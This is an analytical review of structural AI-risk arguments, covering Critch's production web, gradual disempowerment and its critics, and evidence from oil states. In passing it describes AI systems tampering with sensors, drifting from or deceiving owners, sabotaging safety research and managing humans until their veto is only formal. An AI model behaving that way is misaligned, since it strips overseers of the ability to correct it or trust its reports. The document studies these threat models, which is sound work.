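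Critch treats the agent-centred and process-centred accounts as complementary, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give each of them a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary.

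But his versions vary less than they seem to. They change which jobs go first and what the banks do, but the companies always compete, and their real objectives are always whatever happened to come out of training that rewarded productive business. Critch never replaces them with companies that have other objectives. The versions therefore show only that the ending doesn't depend on the order of events, not whether it depends on anybody's goals, which is what the replacement test is about. In a comment on the post, an admiring reader also objected that Critch assumes very efficient markets, whereas big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

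### Earlier stories by Alexander and Christiano

Critch credits several earlier writers, including the blogger Scott Alexander, whose *Ascended Economy?* (2016) describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first the company serves human purposes at every stage, from an inventor who wants to improve the world to a parent who drives a child to football practice. Then software and robots replace its inventor, workers and chief executive. An automated fund buys its shares, and its batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies.

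Alexander's simplest example of an economy without people has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. If each accepts the other's product as payment, they can keep expanding whether or not any person wants steel. Alexander expected such closed loops to be rare and to form only by accident, because the first companies had to sell to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and people ultimately own them all. But he worried that small errors could add up if there were a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a consumer.

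Another forerunner is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it soon becomes clear whether a tactic works. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder to learn this way. In this scenario, AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so society gets much better at reaching measurable goals and hardly better at reaching the others. For instance, companies pursue profit as a measure of what they do for consumers, and eventually earn most of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

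In Christiano's story, people correct each measure as it fails, until the system is too complicated to correct. Countries that try to slow down fall behind. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Christiano meant the story to describe what happens if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, even though it sounds structural.

### Christiano's objection to the production web

Christiano made the same point about Critch's story in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had objected that the management software was not aligned with its owners. Christiano agreed, and asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would aim to maximise production. He thought an aligned company would also automate, trade with other companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but the proceeds would belong to its shareholders, and he asked where it would spend them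 against their interests. He also asked why, if food or oxygen became scarce, the company wouldn't work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories.

One possible answer is that companies that spend money on people grow more slowly than companies that reinvest everything. Christiano thought this effect was far too weak. Suppose owners on average reinvest 99 per cent of their income, but one owner reinvests only 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, then by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's wealth has grown by a factor of

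10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

The owner's share of the economy has fallen by about a third. Christiano's rough estimate was a fall of half, but even then the owner would be 5,000 times richer than before. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take a tiny part of such an economy.

Critch replied that supervision slows a company down. In his scenario, a company's automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to learn what the directors want. The directors notice that these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so they tell the system to run the company without the meetings. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never reach an agreement, and competition law makes one harder to reach.

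Slow decisions can hurt a company more than the dividend in Christiano's calculation. The dividend comes out of profits the company has already made, so paying it only slows the company's growth. Slow decisions raise the company's costs, and if its prices are even slightly too high, it may lose all its customers. The freight company with the obedient system had this problem.

Christiano did not accept that Critch's automated chief executive was aligned. He thought a system was typically misaligned if it kept its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really wanted, or if it took their property and didn't return it when asked. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree. He argued that it is dangerous to treat "almost aligned" as "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero, while 1 stays at 1. But the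 comparison only works if errors build up uncorrected, and a system that notices it is losing touch with its owners' wishes, and asks them, would prevent that.

### Where they still disagreed

The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that governments would let Critch's scenario happen. A few great powers control most of the AI industry, few enough for their leaders to make a deal, and they have regulated companies and invaded countries over much smaller dangers than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders would learn that they and everyone else were about to die. Shulman agreed that competition was dangerous, but mainly because it would lead people to give too much freedom to poorly aligned systems.

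Critch gave a race of this kind at least a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction this century, and thought the danger might grow too gradually for leaders to react. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group forms that cares more about efficient business, and its companies give that culture a small advantage. The other culture copies them to keep up. The business groups on the two sides then cooperate better than the cultures' leaders do, because a simple aim like production is easier to agree on than everything a culture values. The AI systems do what the business groups want, so the values that endanger humanity come from people.

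Christiano asked why the business groups would cooperate so well. If American and Chinese companies both made widgets, an American company that gave its know-how to Chinese competitors would increase the world's output, but it would lose money and competition would drive it out of business. Critch answered that two monopolies might still agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies already make deals like that, and they don't explain why the companies' owners would stop receiving the proceeds.

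The exchange ended with Critch planning another post to clear up the confusion. By then he was saying that the web as a whole was misaligned with human culture, while each part was aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it continue. Both thought better alignment and better cooperation would each help. Christiano still believed that once every system really served its owner, protecting human values would take so few resources that competition would not destroy them. Critch still expected competitors to give up control bit by bit because it would be so hard for them to agree not to.

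One commenter suggested that the disagreement might be about how hard it is to check what an AI system is doing. If a small team can correct the automated chief executive in a couple of days, it has drifted only a little, but if correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, it looks much more like an ordinary misaligned system. Checking may get harder. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argued that AI systems will have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, and that people may also use AI to understand a field well enough to deploy AI in it.

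Soon after Critch's post, Christiano published a similar scenario, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). Every machine in it is misaligned, because each aims for results that people will later judge to be good, whether or not they are. Some machines eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to judge the results. Rohin Shah found the two stories very similar. He thought both required failures of alignment and coordination, and that fixing either problem would make the stories implausible.

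Critch later revised the production web with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the companies no longer aim simply to maximise production. Their software has learned, by imitating human business leaders, to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. This makes the origin of the objective clearer, but it doesn't answer Christiano's objection, because shareholders have no use for market share that never earns them money.

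### Changing one premise at a time

To apply the replacement test, suppose that every company is aligned with its shareholders and the competition continues. The companies would still dismiss their workers and outpace the regulators, and their owners might understand very little of what the companies did. But most of Critch's ending would not happen, because the owners would still receive an income and would get their property back if they asked for it. The companies' systems might also help them reach an agreement with each other, as another commenter pointed out.

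Loyal systems could still fight a disastrous war, as in Steven Byrnes's example. In one commenter's version, the systems make threats that take effect automatically, believing that this will keep their countries safe. A crisis triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for anyone to stop. Shulman replied that systems powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to predict this. The commenter thought that leaders might trust the systems too much because they had done well at other tasks. This is a plausible way for aligned systems to cause a catastrophe, but it comes from poor judgement and mutual threats and doesn't require companies to compete for customers.

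Competition between aligned companies could also end badly for people who own no shares. If machines did all the work, these people would earn no wages and couldn't strike, so they would depend on the owners' generosity or on tax-funded support. That would be power concentration, since the owners would still be in control.

For the pressure test, suppose instead that a single company owns the whole production web and its software has learned to value output for its own sake. The software could still mislead the board, fortify the factories and use up the drinking water. But without rivals, the board could take years to test the software, keep its own engineers and insist on regular meetings, so it would have a better chance of finding the fault in time. Even a monopoly can save money by automating, though, so this ending would be less likely but still possible.

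In the remaining case, the companies are still aligned and competing, but each company's production can cause damage that its owners mostly don't pay for. Suppose there are 1,000 companies, each owned by a different thousandth of the population. A cheaper process would earn each company an extra $1 million, but each company using it would pollute the water supply and cause $3 million of damage, shared equally by everyone. A company's own shareholders bear only $3,000 of the damage it does, so a company that serves them faithfully adopts the process. Once all 1,000 companies adopt it, each group of shareholders has gained $1 million and lost $3 million. Any company that stopped alone would make its owners even worse off.

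This gives one answer to Christiano's question about where an aligned company would act against its shareholders' interests. Each company mainly harms the shareholders of other companies. Another reader made the related comment that a company can raise its share price by poisoning its own shareholders.

Spreading ownership more widely would help, but perhaps not enough. Hart and Zingales (2017) argue in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that when damage can't be fully separated from production, companies should follow the wishes of their shareholders, who could express them by voting. If everyone owned an equal part of all 1,000 companies, they would have good reason to vote against the pollution. But Kahan and Rock (2023) warn that when investors with shares in many companies persuade some of those companies to cut pollution, competitors may respond in ways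 that cancel the benefit. Corporate law also focuses on the interests of a single company, so it is poorly suited to investors who try to protect a whole portfolio.

Governments usually deal with this kind of damage through taxes or bans. Shulman's argument gives good reason to expect them to act if the damage would soon kill everyone, including their leaders. They are less likely to act if the damage is slow or falls mostly on people with little money or political influence, and countries with lax rules might attract the worst polluters. If the companies are aligned, a poisoned region therefore seems much more likely than human extinction. Extinction in this scenario seems to require misaligned companies, a war, or a worldwide disaster that governments see coming but fail to stop.

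### Shutting the web down

The production web does badly on the reversal test. In Critch and Russell's version, people have to agree on when and how to stop the companies by force. At best, they face decades of economic disruption and hardship, possibly including famine. At worst, they fight a war against the companies or die before they can organise a defence. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the companies to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

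People would depend on the companies for food whatever the companies' goals were, but those goals would affect how people could end that dependence. Aligned companies could keep delivering food until people had rebuilt farms and relearned how to run them, if enough owners were willing to pay for it. Misaligned companies might take the land people needed for those farms.

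## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

In Critch's production web, companies stop serving people once they no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and cultures could do the same, even if no AI system seeks power. The paper is the fullest statement of the structural account so far. Its six authors, including Krueger, who objected to dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse, released it in January and published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer. Some of the paper's sharpest critics are also very worried about AI.

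### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "aligned" for whole societies as well as for AI systems. In their sense, an economy is aligned if it broadly gives people what they want. The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems run on human work and thought.
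3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can cause drift in the others.
6. People would therefore probably lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently, and in the worst case could no longer keep themselves alive.

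The careers organisation 80,000 Hours defends the first premise, which may sound too optimistic, in its profile of gradual disempowerment. It grants that societies wage wars and pollute, but notes that humanity has still become more numerous, richer and longer-lived.

The second premise matters most. Explicit control is familiar because people know when they are voting or shopping. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing people. A ruler who wants a strong country has a reason to keep its inhabitants fed and educated, even if the ruler doesn't care about them, because hungry and illiterate people make poor soldiers and pay little tax. Kulveit and colleagues think we overlook this dependence because every society so far has had it.

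Implicit alignment also supports explicit alignment. Governments respect election results partly because citizens who felt cheated could stop working, and the police might side with them. If that is right, people could keep all their formal rights and still lose much of what made those rights effective.

### Economy, culture and state

Most people live on wages, and companies compete for the money people spend. If AI can do nearly any job better and more cheaply, competition pushes employers to stop paying wages, as in the production web, and more of the economy sells to other companies instead of households. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer meet basic needs.

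Until now, all culture, including songs, rumours and religions, has needed people to pass it on, so a belief that quickly ruined everyone who held it could not spread far. AI systems can produce and pass on ideas without suffering the consequences, which removes that limit. People may also gradually hand cultural work over to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of chatbot conversations, suggests that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work no longer reflects human values.

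A state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and fight for it, and they can refuse. Several revolutions succeeded because soldiers would not fire on a crowd. A government that is funded by taxes on AI companies and uses machines to police the streets has less to fear from refusal. States funded by oil already give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need to tax its citizens. Politicians may also come to rely on AI to recommend, draft and explain laws. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end point at which people still vote but automated processes make the real decisions, because institutions have come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck.

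When one of these systems fails people, they normally use another to correct it. If wages disappear, a government can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. If the government ignores its voters, they can organise and fund an opposition. Kulveit and colleagues argue that in their scenario each remedy relies on a system that is also weakening. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it is a bad idea.

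Feedback of this kind can also work in people's favour. Tom Davidson has studied how AI could help a small group to seize power. In his notes on the paper, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he asked why the three systems, which all start out serving people fairly well, wouldn't keep each other that way. One of the paper's co-authors replied that they could just as easily pull each other down. Because feedback can work either way, the fifth premise adds little by itself. The argument also needs something to start the decline, and that has to come from the third premise.

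The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a related danger, which she calls accumulative risk, as distinct from a single decisive takeover. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises her main scenario, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly wear society down. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines this type of risk by its ending, in which a critical event turns accumulated weakness into a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's society therefore collapses, whereas the one that Kulveit and colleagues fear might run extremely well but stop serving people. Failing banks and power cuts would be warning signs of a collapse, but economic statistics could remain excellent while a society stopped serving people.

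### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's first objection, like Christiano's to the production web, is that people would still own everything. Suppose an economy pays $60 in wages and $40 to the owners of companies and land. If machines take over all the work and earn no wages, the whole $100 goes to the owners, who are human, so humans still receive all of the income. A family without savings would lose its entire income. Davidson accepts that wealth would become far more concentrated, but he doesn't see how humans as a whole would lose it.

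AI systems might earn wages if the law allowed it. Davidson thinks competition would then push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computers they run on, since anyone can make more copies, and that governments could tax whatever was left. One reply objected that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, and argued that some AI systems would earn more than they cost to run and invest the difference. Davidson granted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the cost of running the systems.

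Kulveit answered the ownership objection in several ways. As the researcher Beren Millidge had argued, it is hard to own a bit of everything while technology is transforming an economy, because the companies people hold shares in today may not be the ones that grow. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them. Another participant, replying on Kulveit's behalf, added that a person who loses her savings today can go back to work, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments might starve after losing them. Davidson had suggested that the state could give everyone a one-time sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. But people would still need the state to protect those investments for as long as they lived on them.

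Davidson replied that people would have AI systems to invest for them, and that this would fail only if the systems were badly misaligned. The participant who had answered for Kulveit pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies, however good their advice. Another commenter added that the same rules would shut out most AI systems too, leaving the gains with the few people allowed to invest. The replies show that income from capital is a fragile living for most people, but not how that income would pass from human owners to machines.

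One of Kulveit's examples is the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs. Officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the monarch no longer has much say in what they collect or how the government spends it. He thinks human owners could end up in the same position. A commenter replied that English kings lost their power through conflict and the threat of it. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, his son James II lost the throne, and later kings had the French Revolution as a warning. The example supports the claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that the power can be lost without a fight.

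The two sides also disagree about whether money protects people's culture. Davidson thinks that rich humans would still decide which films, ideas and companions sell, and that people would copy those who were visibly flourishing. Kulveit objected that culture largely determines what consumers want. He cited anonymous Twitter accounts that influence American politics but are run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money. The commenter who had discussed the kings gave the example of the French court, which read Voltaire despite his hostility because no loyal writer was as witty. With AI, wit would be easy to produce, so even if pro-human groups paid for only 1 per cent of what AI wrote, that might be enough to make their share as entertaining as the rest.

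### Would AI advisers prevent it?

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the top AI companies could lose power if their AI systems told them the truth. The systems would warn them of the danger, and there would be few enough leaders to negotiate. Because they would deal with each other repeatedly, each could punish the others for cheating. Carl Shulman's objection to the production web is similar.

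In the forum discussion of the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a version of the argument that requires only ordinary self-interest, not cooperation between rivals. Greenblatt thinks that gradual disempowerment would not be an existential problem if each person could have an AI system that tries to do what that person wants. Shareholders and officials would ask their systems where a proposed change was leading, and would vote against it if it would strip them of power.

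Kulveit replied that people at the top of institutions have less freedom than this assumes. In his view, a chief executive or prime minister mostly serves the organisation in exchange for status and money, and the AI systems would serve it too. He imagined someone who asks such a system for advice and learns that avoiding disempowerment would require a massive reform of the government. The system then says it can't help destabilise the government because government overseers are watching it, and offers mental health advice instead.

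Krueger thought that leaders would not have time to take advice, because once AI could simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waited a week for people to think would lose to one that didn't. Greenblatt answered that leaders could let AI run the organisation and still occasionally ask it whether they were about to lose power.

Krueger illustrated the danger with two competing teams, each made up of people and AI. Each week, only the more powerful team survives. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in team B ask for the same, but on the condition that they stay in charge. Krueger expected team A to survive, with its people no longer in charge.

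Greenblatt changed the instructions. The people in team B could ask for as much power as possible for themselves in the long run. A loyal AI system could then compete just as hard as team A's and hand over the winnings later, so if each team starts with a random lead or delay of up to three months, team B should win almost half the time. If nobody has solved alignment, Greenblatt supposed that team B spends an extra month on safety work, with a 50 per cent chance of success. It wins the race only if it began more than a month ahead, and it keeps control only if the safety work succeeds:

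2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6

The chance that people win and stay in control through team B falls from about a half to a sixth. Greenblatt considered this a serious loss to misaligned AI in a race, not an example of gradual disempowerment.

The calculation assumes that team B loses relative strength to safety work only once. Krueger expected the loss to recur, because even a perfectly aligned system is risky to trust until someone has checked it, and careful checking would continue to take a lot of resources. A team that loses 1 per cent of its relative strength every week keeps about 7 per cent of it after five years, compared with 99 per cent if it loses 1 per cent only once. Greenblatt agreed that whether the loss recurs was probably a crux of the disagreement.

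Leaders might also believe the warning and carry on anyway. A co-author who replied to Davidson suggested that many people would accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years even if their AI took over afterwards. Once some leaders accept that trade, others have to follow to stay competitive. Even leaders who want to cooperate have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and often no division is obviously fair.

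Steven Byrnes suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom" as a reason to expect little from the advisers. If people lack wisdom, an AI system that gives them what they want won't supply it. They may want to avoid trouble this year or keep a cherished belief, and the system will help them do that. Byrnes noted that people's wishes for the present often contradict their wishes for the future, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the system failed to follow their wishes. This weakens Christiano's argument about the production web, in which he treated a bad outcome for the owners as a sign of misalignment. Byrnes was unsure about his law, though, because developers could build systems that favour the wishes people would endorse on reflection.

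Relying on advisers may also be risky in itself. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formalizes Kulveit and colleagues' argument mathematically. The AI system in its model can only give advice, but the advice changes how much people rely on the system later, so the system's influence can grow. The system has an aim other than preserving people's power, so the model doesn't cover the loyal advisers that Davidson and Greenblatt have in mind. But people would have to work out whether an adviser is loyal while taking its advice.

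### Does the argument need misaligned AI?

Davidson concluded that every convincing version of the scenario either relies on misaligned AI or leaves power with a few people. Kulveit disagreed, at least under a common definition of alignment. Under that definition, an aligned AI system does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wishes without doing anything egregiously bad. He accepted that the argument would be different for AI that carried out humanity's considered wishes.

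This again raises the question of whose AI it is. Kulveit asked Davidson to imagine the systems that run the American government. If they serve the state as an institution, human officials end up approving whatever the systems propose. If they serve the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson asked why the officials wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' instructions. He also asked why a system that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people. Kulveit would presumably answer that institutions already drift from their official purposes. They do, but for now they are run by people who can object.

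Krueger raised a possibility that doesn't fit neatly into either side's categories. Researchers might solve alignment, but if the safe systems performed worse, competition could lead companies to choose misaligned ones.

Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, doubted that people would lose power completely as long as certain safeguards lasted, such as limits on legal rights for AI. Douglas replied that he could picture serious disempowerment without any of these safeguards fully failing, though he expected the limits on AI rights to start to weaken first. Roger still couldn't see what would stop a politician from campaigning on a promise to feed people rather than build gold statues for AI gods. He asked for a story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

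Davidson tried to write one himself. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete, using AI systems that don't seek power but don't fully serve people either. The systems divert a growing part of the economy to things of no human value. People who profit from this adopt beliefs that justify it, for example that AI deserves to inherit the world or that nobody should worry about events 20 years away. They prefer AI that flatters those beliefs, so the companies stop selling honest systems. Countries can't agree to slow down because none will let another's AI inspect its own, for fear of spying. In the end, people receive less than 1 per cent of what their systems produce.

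Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. He doubts that such mild misalignment would last, because people could assign millions of AIs to research how to fix it. If those AIs were fairly loyal, they would make progress, and the next generation would be more loyal. If they were secretly sabotaging the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The scenario therefore requires AIs that are loyal enough not to sabotage the work but too misaligned to complete it. He also tried to construct a version in which alignment is solved, and guesses that all humans losing power in that case is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

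Power concentration would not necessarily kill everyone else. Greenblatt estimated that feeding all of humanity costs around 1 per cent of the world's output today, and a richer economy could do it with a much smaller share. But someone would have to choose to pay for it. One participant in the discussion of Davidson's notes worried that a government or an oligarch might prefer to spend the resources on something else, such as running simulations of humanity's greatest moments.

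### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objected in August 2026 that these scenarios leave out most of what societies do when they are in trouble. Both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe many feedback loops, but all of them make the danger worse. In Jedlička's view, people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, which can slow a technology or redirect it.

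Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He sees early signs of something similar in hunger strikes outside AI companies, attempts to poison training data and the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites did. He expects conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and people who have lost their work to it. Some people may also resist simply because a machine is telling them what to do.

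Jedlička also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict AI when it wants to. His largest claim is that the upheaval could come before the technology people fear, a scenario he calls a social singularity. If enough people believe machines are about to replace them, their reaction could redirect or stop AI development.

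This is a good correction to any version of the argument that assumes people will stay passive, but not all of Jedlička's historical cases support him. He admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI by stopping work that the studios needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. Regional differences may not last either if cautious regions fall behind, as Dafoe's account of military competition would predict. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolution, but they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it.

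The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. A general strike could stop automation while employers still need most of their staff, but not once machines can do the work. Jedlička thinks people will react early, but he doesn't promise that they will succeed, and he notes that a failed uprising can strengthen the order it opposed.

### Is handing over decisions a loss?

Davidson also questions whether people should mind losing these decisions. He describes humans as often selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, and compares human rule alongside much wiser AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. If AI is really aligned, he thinks refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours likewise notes that some forms of apparent disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management. It worries more that people will hand over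 control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably attain them. A country that let AI design its hospitals and then had healthier citizens would have gained control in this sense, even if no official understood the designs. It would lose control if its citizens could no longer change their minds and choose, for example, smaller hospitals closer to home. So Davidson is right that delegation needn't mean a loss of control, provided people can still change the goals, replace the system, and check whether it is serving them without relying entirely on its own reports.

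### The premises and the tests

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the claim that institutions serve people largely because they need people. If law, habit and decency would keep a government serving people even when it no longer needed their work, automation would do much less damage. The critics' argument requires that at least some people can get AI that is loyal to them personally, and that this loyalty creates too small a disadvantage for competitors to exploit. If the disadvantage persists, even owners and presidents could lose out.

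The replacement test divides the argument into two parts. If other equally capable AI systems with different goals took over the same jobs, employers would still not need workers and governments would still not need soldiers. Most people would lose their bargaining power whatever the systems' goals, so that part of the argument is structural. Whether owners and leaders also lose power depends much more on the systems' goals, because systems loyal to them could probably protect them.

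Competition speeds the process up, but the pressure test shows it may not be necessary. A world government without rivals could afford to keep people in important jobs, but it would still save money by replacing them, and any ruler might prefer soldiers who can't refuse an order. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that even a single AI system whose goal is human welfare could bring about the same result with no competitors. People's power to overrule the system gets in the way of its plans, so it has a reason to manage them until their authority is only formal. Most developers would reject a disposition to manage people this way, so the system is misaligned by the narrow definition, though its goal may be benign. Without competition, then, the end state can come from the kind of failure the agent-centred account describes.

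*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a strict reversal test, under which a loss of influence would count as permanent only if people had also lost every realistic means of getting it back. Davidson expects a slow decline to leave time for a response, and says work on the problem can mostly wait until the problem is visible. But strikes, tax revolts and soldiers' refusal to shoot are effective only while someone needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People might still be comfortable as they lose those means, and see no reason to use them while they still can.

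## Oil states and chatbot conversations as tests of the argument

Kulveit and colleagues claim that states serve people largely because they need them. The nearest available test is governments that use oil revenue in place of most taxes, although no government has yet managed without its people's work. The gradual disempowerment argument also assumes that people will willingly hand over their judgement, even if no AI system is trying to take it. Records of chatbot conversations give some evidence about this assumption.

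### Does oil keep dictatorships in power?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured oil wealth as the value of fuel exports relative to the size of the economy. He tested whether those exports predicted a country's score five years later, after controlling for its income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

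Oil exports predicted lower scores. An increase of one standard deviation went with a fall of about half a point, and a country as reliant on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower. Exports of metals and ores had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs many people, who receive most of the money, whereas a mine or an oil field employs few and the state can take much of the profit. This fits the claim that governments listen to people whose work they need.

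Ross also tested how oil has this effect. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and company taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this made the oil effect 17 per cent smaller. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 per cent, and allowing for military spending by 6 per cent. None of these explains most of the effect. The influence of taxes also faded when Ross looked two or three years ahead instead of one, so the evidence that taxing people makes governments listen to them is weaker than the evidence that oil and dictatorship go together.

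Comparing countries with each other can mislead, because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in much more than oil. The usual remedy is to compare each country only with its own past. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the oil effect was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, addressed the same concern in a much larger study, with data going back to 1800. They examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and found that as resource income grew, democracy declined in only eight, increased in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

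Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data and found two problems. First, most of the 53 countries had become more democratic, but countries without oil had moved further and faster toward democracy. Second, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data offered little evidence about oil.

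Between 1940 and 1980, the chance that a country would become democratic in a given year was about 1.7 per cent, with or without oil. Between 1981 and 2002, it was 3.70 per cent for countries without much oil and 1.56 per cent for oil producers. At those rates, a dictatorship without oil had about a 56 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within the 22 years, and one with oil had about a 29 per cent chance. For countries producing more than $500 of oil per person, the yearly chance was 0.74 per cent.

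Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate raised their own share of the profits from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. If this explanation is right, it supports Kulveit and colleagues' premise better than the original correlation did, because the oil had always been there but became a problem for democracy only when it freed governments from needing other income. But oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove their explanation without better data on nationalisation.

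The size of the effect is also uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimated that a rise of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 1 point over five years if they assumed the effect began after 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed it began after 1984. Both figures probably understate the effect in dictatorships, because they average over all countries and oil doesn't seem to weaken existing democracies.

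Ross is hardly neutral about a challenge to his own finding, although he and Andersen used their critics' data. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) wrote that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner more cautiously suggest that the curse may exist only in certain periods or places. They note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while resource money helped them industrialise, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

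### From the resource curse to the intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this research to AI. They expect AI that can do people's jobs to affect governments and companies much as oil affects a ruler. In the summary, they predict that powerful actors will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, just as resource-rich states neglect citizens whose work they don't tax.

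Not every oil state neglects its citizens. Ross found that many case studies describe governments spending oil money on their citizens to keep them from demanding a say, and a Kuwaiti can live comfortably with little political power. The oil evidence therefore supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment. But these rulers spend the money because angry citizens are dangerous, and a ruler with nothing to fear from citizens would have less reason to spend it.

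Norway is the most hopeful case. In 1995 fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of its economy, a larger share than in Ross's latest figures for Iran, and Norway was one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had adopted its constitution in 1814 and given all adults the vote in 1913, long before it found its first big oil field in 1969. When the money arrived, Norwegians already had parties, courts, unions and newspapers that could watch how the government spent it. If such institutions can protect people after a government stops depending on its citizens, countries could prepare for AI by strengthening those institutions now.

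Norway was also fairly rich before it found oil, and it is hard to tell which advantage mattered more. Ross's model suggests that a new oil field producing $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that comparing Norway with the Congo cannot prove that good institutions made the difference, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

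Norway's government also never stopped needing its people, most of whom kept working outside the oil industry and paying tax. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a large oil income alongside taxes, but not what happens when people's work is no longer worth paying for.

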